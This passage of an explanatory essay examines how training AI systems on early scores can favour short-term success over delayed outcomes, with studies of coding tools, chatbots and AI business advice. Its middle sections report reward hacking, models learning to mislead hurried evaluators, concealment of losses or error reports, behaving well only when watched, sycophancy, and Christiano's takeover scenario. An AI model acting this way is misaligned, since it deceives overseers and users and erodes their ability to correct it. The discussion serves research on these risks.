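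No algorithm can fix this, because the old results don't contain the missing information. If the changes followed a pattern, old results could still help. For example, a shop with a one-year delay can use last December's sales to plan for this December. Some researchers therefore measure how much the target moves. *Risk-averse learning with delayed feedback* (2024) uses the *path length* of the best decisions, which is the total distance they move over time. When the path length is short, as in a market that shifts gradually, a learner with old results may still be roughly right.

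### When actions change what happens next

An AI system's advice can change the conditions under which it gives later advice. Suppose a company's first decision commits it permanently to one of two software platforms, and the one it picks costs an extra ρ every day. Its ordinary regret after ten years is only ρ, because the other choice would have been better on the first day and no action available after that would have avoided the cost. But if the company had chosen the other platform at the start, it would have saved 3,650ρ.

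*Policy regret* counts these lasting effects by comparing the learner's results with what would have happened if it had acted differently from the beginning. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) restates a 2012 result that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can generally keep policy regret growing more slowly than T if an opponent can adapt to everything the learner has ever done. The paper instead proves a bound for ordinary regret, assuming that the opponent reacts to the learner's actions only after a delay.

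A *Markov decision process* represents these effects with a state, such as a company's cash and contracts, that each action can change and that affects later losses. The bandit bounds still apply in one simple case, where the process runs in separate episodes that all start in the same state. A customer-service system that handles unrelated calls comes close to this case. The learner can treat each complete policy as one action and each call as one round.

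However, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten states with two choices in each give 1,024 policies. Over 3,650 episodes, the part of the bound that does not depend on delay, ρ√(KT), is then about 1,930ρ, where ρ is now the largest possible loss in an episode. A useful algorithm has to exploit the connections between states. Neu and colleagues studied such processes in 2010 and 2014, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues credit the techniques from that work with the earlier ρ√(dKT) bound for delayed bandits.

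In business strategy, a company seldom returns to its starting state. If it has spent its reserves, for example, it begins the next year without them.

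## Why can training favour early success over later results?

The bounds in learning theory assume that the learner eventually gets the correct loss for each decision. A developer who doesn't want to wait two years may instead score a decision on what is known after a week or a quarter, and never revise the score. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely, whatever happens later. A later harm affects training only if the score already accounts for it, for example because an evaluator expected the harm and marked the action down.

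Suppose an AI system advises a company on promotions and can recommend one of two actions. Action A earns 10 in the first quarter and loses 4 in each of quarters 3 to 8, for a total of −14. Action B earns 6 in the first quarter and nothing afterward. The table gives the running totals.

| End of quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −6 | −14 |
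| Action B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A scores higher than B in any evaluation before the end of quarter 3, because the evaluation leaves out all the later losses. A company that knew all the figures would choose B unless it discounted future money by more than about 37% per quarter, so ordinary impatience doesn't explain the result.

The system can settle on A quite quickly. Suppose it starts by choosing A half the time, and the company scores each decision after one quarter and retrains daily. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the log-odds of choosing A by:

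η × p(1 − p) × (score of A − score of B)

Here p is the current probability of choosing A, and η is the learning rate. The difference in scores is 4. With η = 0.1, the system chooses A more than 90% of the time after 33 updates. By the time the first losses appear, about three months after the first scores, it chooses A about 97% of the time. The company will still bear six quarters of losses from each of those choices.

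A rough forecast would be enough to prevent this. A's later losses come to 24, and B scores higher if the evaluator deducts more than 4 for them. An evaluator who expected only a fifth of the real loss would deduct 4.8 and still rank the two actions correctly.

### Unforeseen, unrewarded and hidden costs

Training can favour A even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone. The system may not predict that A leads to worse results later. If A is a deep discount, and the training data contain nothing about what customers do when discounts end, the system cannot predict that they will leave. Better data would help in this case.

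More knowledge does not help if the model foresees the later harm but gets no reward for avoiding it. When asked for a forecast, the model might correctly predict that the customers will leave in quarter 3. But if A has always scored 10 and B has always scored 6, training will have made the model recommend A anyway. A developer can look for this problem by asking for the forecast and the recommendation separately and comparing them.

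The system may also hide later losses because hiding them raises its score. Suppose a manager reads each proposal and scores A at 5 if the proposal mentions the later losses and at 10 if it doesn't. If B's score is between 5 and 10, A wins only when its proposal leaves out the losses. Even if the first omission is an accident, training will make omissions more common.

This is an example of *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that learn to please human evaluators, or the models that predict their judgments, at the expense of the real task. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the difficulty of detecting concealment to that of catching the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during his sport's crackdown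 on drugs. It came out only later that he had been using them and had run a sophisticated operation to hide it.

### Training against hurried evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback could unintentionally make errors harder to detect. The models used, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, are small and old by current standards, but the experiment shows the selection mechanism clearly.

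For the programming task, each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program was correct if it passed them all. Wen and colleagues based the training reward on only the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. After training, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the training reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

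For the other task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer. One version of the model trained on a reward learned from human judgments of this same task. Another used a reward learned from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed after training. The figures for accepted errors cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

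| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two-test reward | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 seconds on each of the original model's.

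The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's own three to five tests, which it had never seen. Its wrong programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. On the question task, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This comparison is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

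It is less clear whether the models were hiding errors they had recognized. Wen and colleagues tested this with a *probe*, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the models in this experiment, the probe did little better than chance. The models may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

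The experiment is only indirect evidence about delays of months. The correct answers already existed, and the evaluators lacked only the time to find them. A company waiting 18 months for the result of a strategy can't find the answer by working harder today. Long delays could make the problem better, because a failed strategy may eventually become obvious to everyone, while a subtle bug can stay hidden. They could also make it worse, because a system that advises a company for months can influence what the company measures, and a fixed set of test questions doesn't capture that. To measure the effect of the delay itself, researchers would have to train copies of one model on scores taken at different dates and follow all their decisions to the end.

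### Reward hacking in newer models

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about its tool use and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both tendencies declined in a comparison model that did not learn to cheat. This suggests that a flawed reward on one task can encourage concealment elsewhere. But the paper tracked these changes over training steps, so its results don't show how such a model's advice would turn out a year later.

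In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of reward hacking in the weight updates. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, the direction of the updates changed much more in runs where the model learned to exploit shortcuts than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions taken from a clean reference delayed the shortcuts and preserved more of the model's performance on the real task.

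This could give a developer more time to notice a problem, but Deng and colleagues' method requires a reference known to be clean. In mathematics, a developer can check the answers, but if a hidden problem takes 18 months to appear, the developer may not yet know which of its earlier training runs were clean.

A model can also exploit early feedback without any retraining. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes how language models can adapt their outputs to feedback within a conversation or a longer loop while their weights stay fixed. An AI adviser that keeps notes on which proposals its manager liked could start leaving out unwelcome forecasts within a day, long before anyone knows whether the proposals worked.

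### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

Christiano applied the same idea to whole societies in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which works. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can observe the answer soon enough. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice would be good for Bob.

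Christiano argued that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for achieving any goal that people can measure quickly. Police forces could become much better at reducing reported crime without getting equally good at preventing crime, and companies could get better at raising profits without serving their customers better. At first, people would notice the problems and improve the measures. As the systems became more complicated, the repairs would depend on trial and error, and therefore on measurable goals. Eventually people might lose the ability to steer society, and there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

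Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to several steps in Christiano's argument. Some of the behaviour Christiano described, such as extortion and suppressing evidence, requires long-term planning. Ngo asked how anyone would train a system on whether a particular kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later. Slow feedback makes such training difficult too. He also thought systems with such general abilities would be easier to train towards vague goals, just as people can follow loose instructions.

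Ngo doubted that competition would force companies and governments to hand over control. The largest technology companies have plenty of money to spare, governments heavily regulate sectors such as finance and healthcare, and many public institutions barely respond to the measures they already have. The effects of different systems pursuing different simple goals might mostly cancel out. He also pointed out that a technology can optimize a crude measure and still do a lot of good, as search engines have done.

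Ngo later stopped fully endorsing this critique, because Christiano said he had not meant his argument to apply only to narrow systems. Christiano argued that organizations with measurable goals tend to succeed and gain control of more resources. Ngo replied that a company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximizes *sustainable* growth. Christiano considered long-term profit and survival measurable goals too, and thought companies do well partly because these goals line up with shorter-term measures.

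Ngo's point about bankruptcy is persuasive if the company that chooses A bears the later losses itself, because competitors that chose B will be 20 ahead after two years. If the losses fall on its customers or the public, the company keeps its gain of 10, and the market does little to correct it. Even a company that bears the losses itself may take A's early profit as a sign of success and expand before the losses begin.

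Ngo and Christiano disagree mainly about how training generalizes. Ngo expects developers to teach good reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then use the systems on slower tasks. He sees little reason why such systems would favour easily measured goals on the slower tasks. Christiano agrees that this could work and would be one way to solve the problem. But a system that has learned to plan for good measurements over 100 days might also plan for good measurements over 10,000 days. It could get better at long-range planning without giving more weight to what people failed to measure.

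Christiano wrote in the comments on *What failure looks like* that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also said the first part of his story was misleading in that the period it describes could be short. In reply to Carl Shulman, he suggested that about a year might pass between losing control and a takeover by force. If so, decisions whose results take 18 months to appear would provide very little warning.

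### Longer evaluation windows and revised rewards

A company that discovers A's losses can start scoring decisions at the end of quarter 4, when B leads by 6 to 2. Suppose action C is the same as A except that its six quarterly losses start in quarter 5. C scores 10 under the new rule, so training favours it. If the company then discovers C's losses and extends the window to eight quarters, C's score falls to −6 and B wins again. But an action whose losses start in quarter 9 would still beat B under that rule.

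Each extension corrects a mistake, and if few actions have costs after two years, the company may have corrected most of these mistakes. But it now waits longer for every score. Going from one quarter to eight multiplies the delay by 8 and the square-root regret bound by about 2.8.

The developer can avoid this wait by revising old rewards. It gives A a score of 10 after the first quarter, trains on that score, and then lowers it to 6, 2 and eventually −14 as the losses come in. The system always has a recent score to learn from, and its training reflects later results as they arrive. However, the company still bears the losses from decisions made before the revisions.

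Developers could also change how they combine the results. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research on models that receive a reward for each step of their reasoning. Valuing a step by the lowest future reward, instead of the sum of future rewards, substantially reduced reward hacking. If the company applied this rule to quarterly results, A and B would tie at the end of quarter 2, because the worst quarterly result so far would be zero for both. B would win at the end of quarter 3, one quarter earlier than it does with sums. However, the company would also reject a very profitable investment because of one bad quarter. The survey also warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

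Longer windows and revised rewards may also teach a system to plan further ahead for a good evaluation. Suppose an AI system that writes software is rewarded based on error reports in the first hour after release, and it learns to suppress those reports. Months later, the developer finds out by talking to users, gives those releases a low score and retrains the system. The system may learn to leave error reports alone, or it may learn to suppress them only when nobody will find out later. Both policies would get the same reward on every release in the data, so the rewards would not favour the honest one.

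Selection can have this effect even without retraining on the bad cases. Imagine 100 systems, of which 95 suppress error reports whenever that helps them within the hour. The other five pursue results years away and behave well as long as someone might catch them. If the developer catches and removes the 95, only those five remain. In a comment on his 2019 essay, Christiano made the related point that a capable system with a long-term goal of its own could work out that it should do well in training, and training would then select it.

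Donald Hobson, another commenter on the essay, was more optimistic because a system that learns by trial and error has to fail in public first. In his example, an AI system controls a city's traffic lights, and nobody has told it that crashes are bad. It would have to cause several crashes that were clearly its fault before learning to cause only crashes that people would blame on someone else. By then, the city would probably have shut it down or changed it substantially. He expected failures like this to make people more cautious about using such systems.

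Companies also have good reason to investigate when an AI system's tampering costs them money. But retraining on the known cases is usually the cheapest way to make the visible problem disappear, and it can produce a system that hides its failures better. A long delay before outcomes are known slows this process, because retraining gives the system less information about which failures people eventually discover. The delay also gives people fewer warnings, and more decisions depend on each one.

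As a precaution, developers can keep some late results out of training and use them only for testing. If a system has learned to avoid only the failures that its developer has already punished, an independent audit after 18 months may find others. The developer will then want to train on those findings, but checking whether that worked will require a new audit and another 18-month wait.

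## What later costs have been measured in AI use?

Most field research on AI use compares an early measure of AI-assisted work, such as the amount of code written or a user's satisfaction, with something observed weeks or months later. It does not compare models trained on early scores with models trained on later ones. Several studies have found a gap between the early and later measures. Training on early scores could cause such a gap, but so could a model that was not good enough for the job, or the way people used it. Retraining on later scores would do little about a gap caused by how people used the model.

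Software has the best records, because developers keep a dated record of every change, called a *commit*. A *pull request* is a proposed change that other developers can review before someone merges it into the project, and a *release* is a version packaged for users. *Technical debt* is the extra work that a quick fix creates later.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor code editor between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using Cursor, and followed both groups until August 2025. It used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters, so that trends common to both groups cancel out.

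In the first month, adopters added several times as much code as they otherwise would have, but after two months the gain had disappeared. Code complexity, an estimate of how hard the code is to follow, rose by an average of 41.6%, and the number of warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30.3%. Both stayed high. Duplicated code did not change significantly.

He and colleagues also estimated how much complexity slows later work. Their coefficient of −0.718, on a logarithmic scale, means that doubling a project's complexity cuts the code added in the next month by 39%, since 2^(−0.718) is about 0.61. (The paper's text gives 64.5%, which is the rise that would follow from halving complexity.) By the same formula, a 41.6% increase in complexity cuts new code by about 22%. Cursor almost tripled new code in that model, so technical debt explains only a small part of the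 lost speed. He and colleagues think many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects kept some of the gain in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files.

Much of the extra complexity came from having more code. After allowing for each project's size and pace, adopting Cursor increased complexity by about 9%. He and colleagues suggest that training may prioritise passing tests over readability, which would be an example of training favouring early success. However, they had no data on training and did not know which models the projects used. They measured the complexity and warnings directly, but estimated the resulting slowdown statistically. The projects used models from 2024 and the first eight months of 2025.

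### More code than releases

A reward based on early output can overstate the final benefit even if nothing gets worse. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, using data from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

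| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain was 180% when measured in commits but 30% when measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If output depends equally on code and human review, then at this elasticity doubling the code without adding review raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

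The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared across four app marketplaces combined since mid-2025, with sharp rises in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a smaller share attracted even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

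Releases did increase, so this is more a missing benefit than a cost. The human bottleneck is the likely cause, and better training would remove it only if AI systems took over the later stages or produced code that needed less review. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Their May 2026 paper covers recent agents, but its estimates pool several years of models.

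### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

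Early measures of quality showed little decline. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to start a new feature there.

Code review changed much more. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, so roughly nine times as many went through without any human review.

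This is a favourable result for the first weeks after a change. It is weaker evidence about later years, because developers may never undo a badly designed feature. The company rarely used its AI label before June 2025, so nearly all the labelled code was less than a year old when the data ended. He and colleagues say that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or maintainability. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly. If such problems appear, it may be partly because people stopped reading the code, whatever the models' training rewarded.

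The company's results are compatible with those from the Cursor projects, because a change can make code more complex without breaking anything. The company also used newer models. The latest, Claude Opus 4.6, was about five months old when the paper appeared in July 2026.

He and colleagues also cite a 2026 controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which developers extended code that other people had written with AI help. The experiment found no maintainability penalty. This result deserves considerable weight because the experiment examined the later work directly instead of relying on a complexity score.

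### Patches that pass the tests

Developers can also ask an experienced person to predict whether a change will cause trouble. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check fixes for real software faults. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

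The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had merged years before, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

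Some of the rejected patches did not fix the fault or broke other code, which are ordinary failures that the tests missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems, and the models had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would usually get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was noticeably weaker in that area.

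The later problems in this study are inferred, because nobody merged the patches and tracked the results. The five models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the newest was about five months old when METR published the study in March 2026.

### Agents that extend their own code

A more direct way to measure technical debt is to make someone build on the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent received new requirements and the code it had written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. In one problem, the agent first had to write a tool that searches Python files, then add support for JavaScript and C++, and later for three more languages. An agent that wrote the first version around the details of Python had to rewrite much of it.

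Orlanski and colleagues measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity found in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 50%. If the agent then adds a new feature to the large function, bringing it to 40 paths and 225 lines, its mass becomes 600 and erosion rises to 75%.

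Erosion increased over the course of 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant code increased in 75.5%. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last. No model passed every test on any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the stages. (Orlanski and colleagues had dropped any problem that a leading agent could solve in one go, so low scores were likely.)

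The agents' code was also twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-run projects, and it deteriorated faster. I put less weight on this comparison because mature projects with several contributors differ in many ways from small programs written from scratch.

Prompts that asked for good design reduced the initial redundancy by up to about a third, but they did not slow the deterioration, and they made each stage about 12% more expensive. The choice of model made more difference, though newer versions didn't always reduce erosion. It averaged 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose slightly from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

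*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) notes that costs may rise in a sequence like this because the later tasks are harder or because the earlier code is worse. It separates the two causes with paired comparisons of what later agents achieve on code with and without an accepted change.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested pairs of tasks in which the second built on the first. It found that starting from an agent's code often made the second task harder, even after this single step. It had to exclude cases where the agent's first change had already solved the second task, and these may have included some of the agent's best work. It also used AI agents for the second task, whereas the experiment by Borg and colleagues used human developers. Code that confuses an agent may not trouble a person, or vice versa.

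These experiments measured the later harm directly, though over a few tasks rather than years. They don't show whether training caused it. Training a model only to pass the current tests doesn't reward it for leaving tidy code, so the argument about early scores would predict erosion. But a model that was poor at design would produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on the current stage alone and another on the results of later stages.

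### Professional skill

Software records show what happened to the code but much less about how the tool affected the person using it. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that current training neglects such effects on users. Developers reward models largely for replies that people like at the time. The researchers call this focus on immediate preferences, with too little attention to longer-term consequences, *alignment myopia*. They review possible harms to thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their own lives.

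Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists' use of AI for a year. They found that the specialists became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. An evaluation after the first month would have measured mainly the gain in productivity.

Denton and colleagues attribute the loss to lack of practice. If they are right, it came from how people used the tool, and a more accurate tool could make it worse by giving them even less reason to work through cases themselves. The loss also affects online correction, because specialists need their expertise to notice when the AI system is wrong. Determining how much of the loss AI caused would require comparing these specialists with similar colleagues who worked without it.

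The evidence on learning is more mixed. Denton and colleagues report that tutoring software improved learning before generative AI existed, and that newer systems can support learning if they are designed to make students do enough of the work. When they aren't, AI use can weaken students' learning and their judgement of what they know. People who work with AI on creative projects but keep control of the main ideas can still feel that the result is their own.

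### Weeks of conversation with a chatbot

Some effects are visible only across many conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. An evaluator may learn little from a single mention, but a steady increase over several months is a much clearer warning.

Mitchell and colleagues describe several controlled studies that followed people for weeks:

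- Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different conditions for four weeks of conversations with a ChatGPT model and measured loneliness and contact with other people.
- Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a 21-day randomised trial of a companion chatbot.
- Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested for four weeks whether models that seek a relationship make people psychologically dependent.
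- Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied three weeks of conversations with sycophantic AI.
- Skjuve and colleagues (2023) followed feelings of intimacy and the sharing of personal information for 12 weeks.

The study most relevant to training on early scores is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, whose title states its finding. Denton and colleagues also cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2026), in which sycophantic replies made people less inclined to accept responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o had already suggested that rewarding users' immediate ratings can make a model more sycophantic. Together, these results support each step from early reward to later harm, but they come from different models and different people, and none of these studies followed a single model from its training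 reward to its effect on users.

Other results are favourable. Denton and colleagues report that companion chatbots can reduce chronic loneliness and improve well-being among people who already have a moderate social network. Practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident in the real one. Denton and colleagues also cite a null result from a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues. According to its title, people readily follow personal advice from AI, "but it does not improve their well-being".

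Participants who leave early can bias such trials. Suppose 20 of 100 users lose 10 points on a well-being scale and the rest don't change, so the average loss is 2 points. If half of those who got worse drop out, the average loss among the remaining 90 is 1.1 points. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that people who agree to take part may not be typical. Most of the outcomes are also self-reported.

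The trials are shorter than the time over which the harms that worry these researchers would develop, but they still take up much of a model's life. A 12-week trial that began on GPT-5.5's launch day would last for almost half of the model's time in ChatGPT, and the data would still have to be analysed. The results of Skjuve and colleagues date from 2023, so the chatbot they studied is at least three years old. Those results may still describe how people become attached to a chatbot, but they can't show whether a current model encourages attachment as much.

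### Longer measures of the wrong thing

Developers of recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that a platform shows its users, first trained these systems to win clicks and views. Many later turned to longer-term measures, such as whether users keep coming back. Denton and colleagues argue that this change often failed to protect users and sometimes made problems such as addiction worse. A lonely person who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot may still be a paying customer a year later, which would count as a success for a system trained to retain customers.

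Denton and colleagues would like developers to train on evidence about well-being instead, but they acknowledge that people disagree about what well-being is and who should decide. The evidence is also hard to collect on a large scale because diaries and repeated surveys are slow and expensive. Their results usually appear after the developer has finished the model, and even then it is difficult to connect a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour. A person who feels lonelier after a year of using a chatbot may also have moved to a new city or lost a job.

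## Can a delayed outcome be traced to AI advice?

When a late result arrives, someone still has to work out whether the AI system's advice caused it. Suppose an AI system advises a furniture company to open a second shop, and the company does so in March. A recession starts in September, and the company closes the following year. The owner may blame the advice, but the company might have failed in the recession even with one shop.

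Statisticians define the effect of the advice as the difference between two *potential outcomes*:

effect = Y(advice) − Y(no advice)

Suppose a company loses $400,000 after getting advice from an AI. The effect of the advice is the difference between that result and what the company would have made or lost without it. If the company would have lost $300,000 anyway, the advice cost it $100,000. If the owner would otherwise have spent the money on a warehouse and lost $450,000, the advice saved $50,000. Nobody can observe this *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the advice, and waiting longer doesn't reveal it.

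"No advice" also needs a definition. Without the AI system, the owner might have hired a consultant, asked a cousin or used another chatbot, and the effect of the AI's advice depends on which of these it is compared with.

Researchers can't determine how AI advice affected a single company, but they can estimate its average effect by comparing many companies that got advice with many that didn't. This works only if the two groups would have done equally well without the advice.

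### Why simple comparisons mislead

*Confounding* occurs when a factor that affects both who receives advice and how things turn out distorts a comparison. Suppose 10% of healthy companies and 40% of troubled ones fail within two years, and AI advice lowers each figure by 5 percentage points. If troubled companies make up 80% of those that ask for advice and 20% of those that don't, then 29% of the advised companies fail, compared with 16% of the others. The advice appears to raise the failure rate by 13 points, although it lowers it by 5.

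An owner often knows that a customer is leaving long before the loss appears in any record, and may ask for advice because of it. An analyst working from records may therefore not know which companies were already in trouble, which makes it hard to compare companies in similar condition.

Companies also follow only some of the advice they get. Comparing companies that followed the advice with companies that ignored it brings the confounding back, because a company with spare cash and a good manager is more likely both to act on a suggestion and to do well regardless.

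A long delay leaves more time for other events to affect the result. A recession that hits advised and unadvised companies equally doesn't bias a comparison between them, but it can bias a before-and-after comparison of one company.

Advice to one company can also change the results of another, which statisticians call *interference*. Suppose a street has two bakeries. If one opens an hour earlier on an AI system's advice, it takes $200 a day in profit from the other and pays $50 in extra wages. In a trial where one bakery on each such street gets the advice, the advised bakeries end up $150 a day better off and their competitors $200 worse off, so the advice seems to be worth $350 a day. If both bakeries get the same advice, neither gains any customers and each loses $50 a day. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising whole streets or towns, but they then have far fewer independent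 units to compare.

### How many cases a trial needs

Even a fair comparison can miss a real effect if the results vary a lot. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each of its two groups needs about this many cases:

16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

At the 5% significance level, a trial of useless advice would show an effect only one time in 20. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,600 cases per group. If only 30% of companies follow the advice and it has no effect on the rest, the average effect falls to 0.03 standard deviations, and detecting it requires about 17,800 cases per group.

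### A trial with 640 Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran what they believe was the first trial of whether AI advice improves business performance, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). The trial lasted from May to November 2023 and covered 640 owners of small businesses across Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI and surveyed them three times. They then gave 322 of them, chosen at random, access to a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was set up to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions for a business with little money.

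The other 318 owners got links to standard business training guides. These served as a placebo because earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides. Both groups received some help and regular reminders, so attention alone was less likely to produce a difference between them.

The researchers surveyed the owners four more times over about two months, asking about sales and profits in the past week and the past month, and combined the answers into one index. Almost all the owners (97%) completed every survey.

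On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The 2024 paper estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the researchers had also registered a plan to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median before the trial. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and the high performers may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the harm is stronger. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect.)

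The trial found no significant average effect, but it could have missed a useful one. By the rule above, a trial with 320 owners per group can reliably detect an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations. The confidence interval suggests that repeated surveys and adjustment for earlier results lowered this to about 0.16, roughly as much as doubling the sample would have. That is still about 17% of the control group's average monthly profit. The International Growth Centre estimates that classroom training for very small businesses typically raises sales by only about 5%. If sales vary as much as they did in the Kenyan control group, detecting a gain of that size would take about 8,500 owners per group by the same rule.

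### Why weaker businesses may have done worse

High- and low-performing owners asked similar questions and got similar suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an owner's group from the advice they received, and it did no better than chance. They concluded that the groups differed in which suggestions they chose to follow.

Low performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business. High performers more often described ideas suited to their own situation. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' later account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash owner who sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

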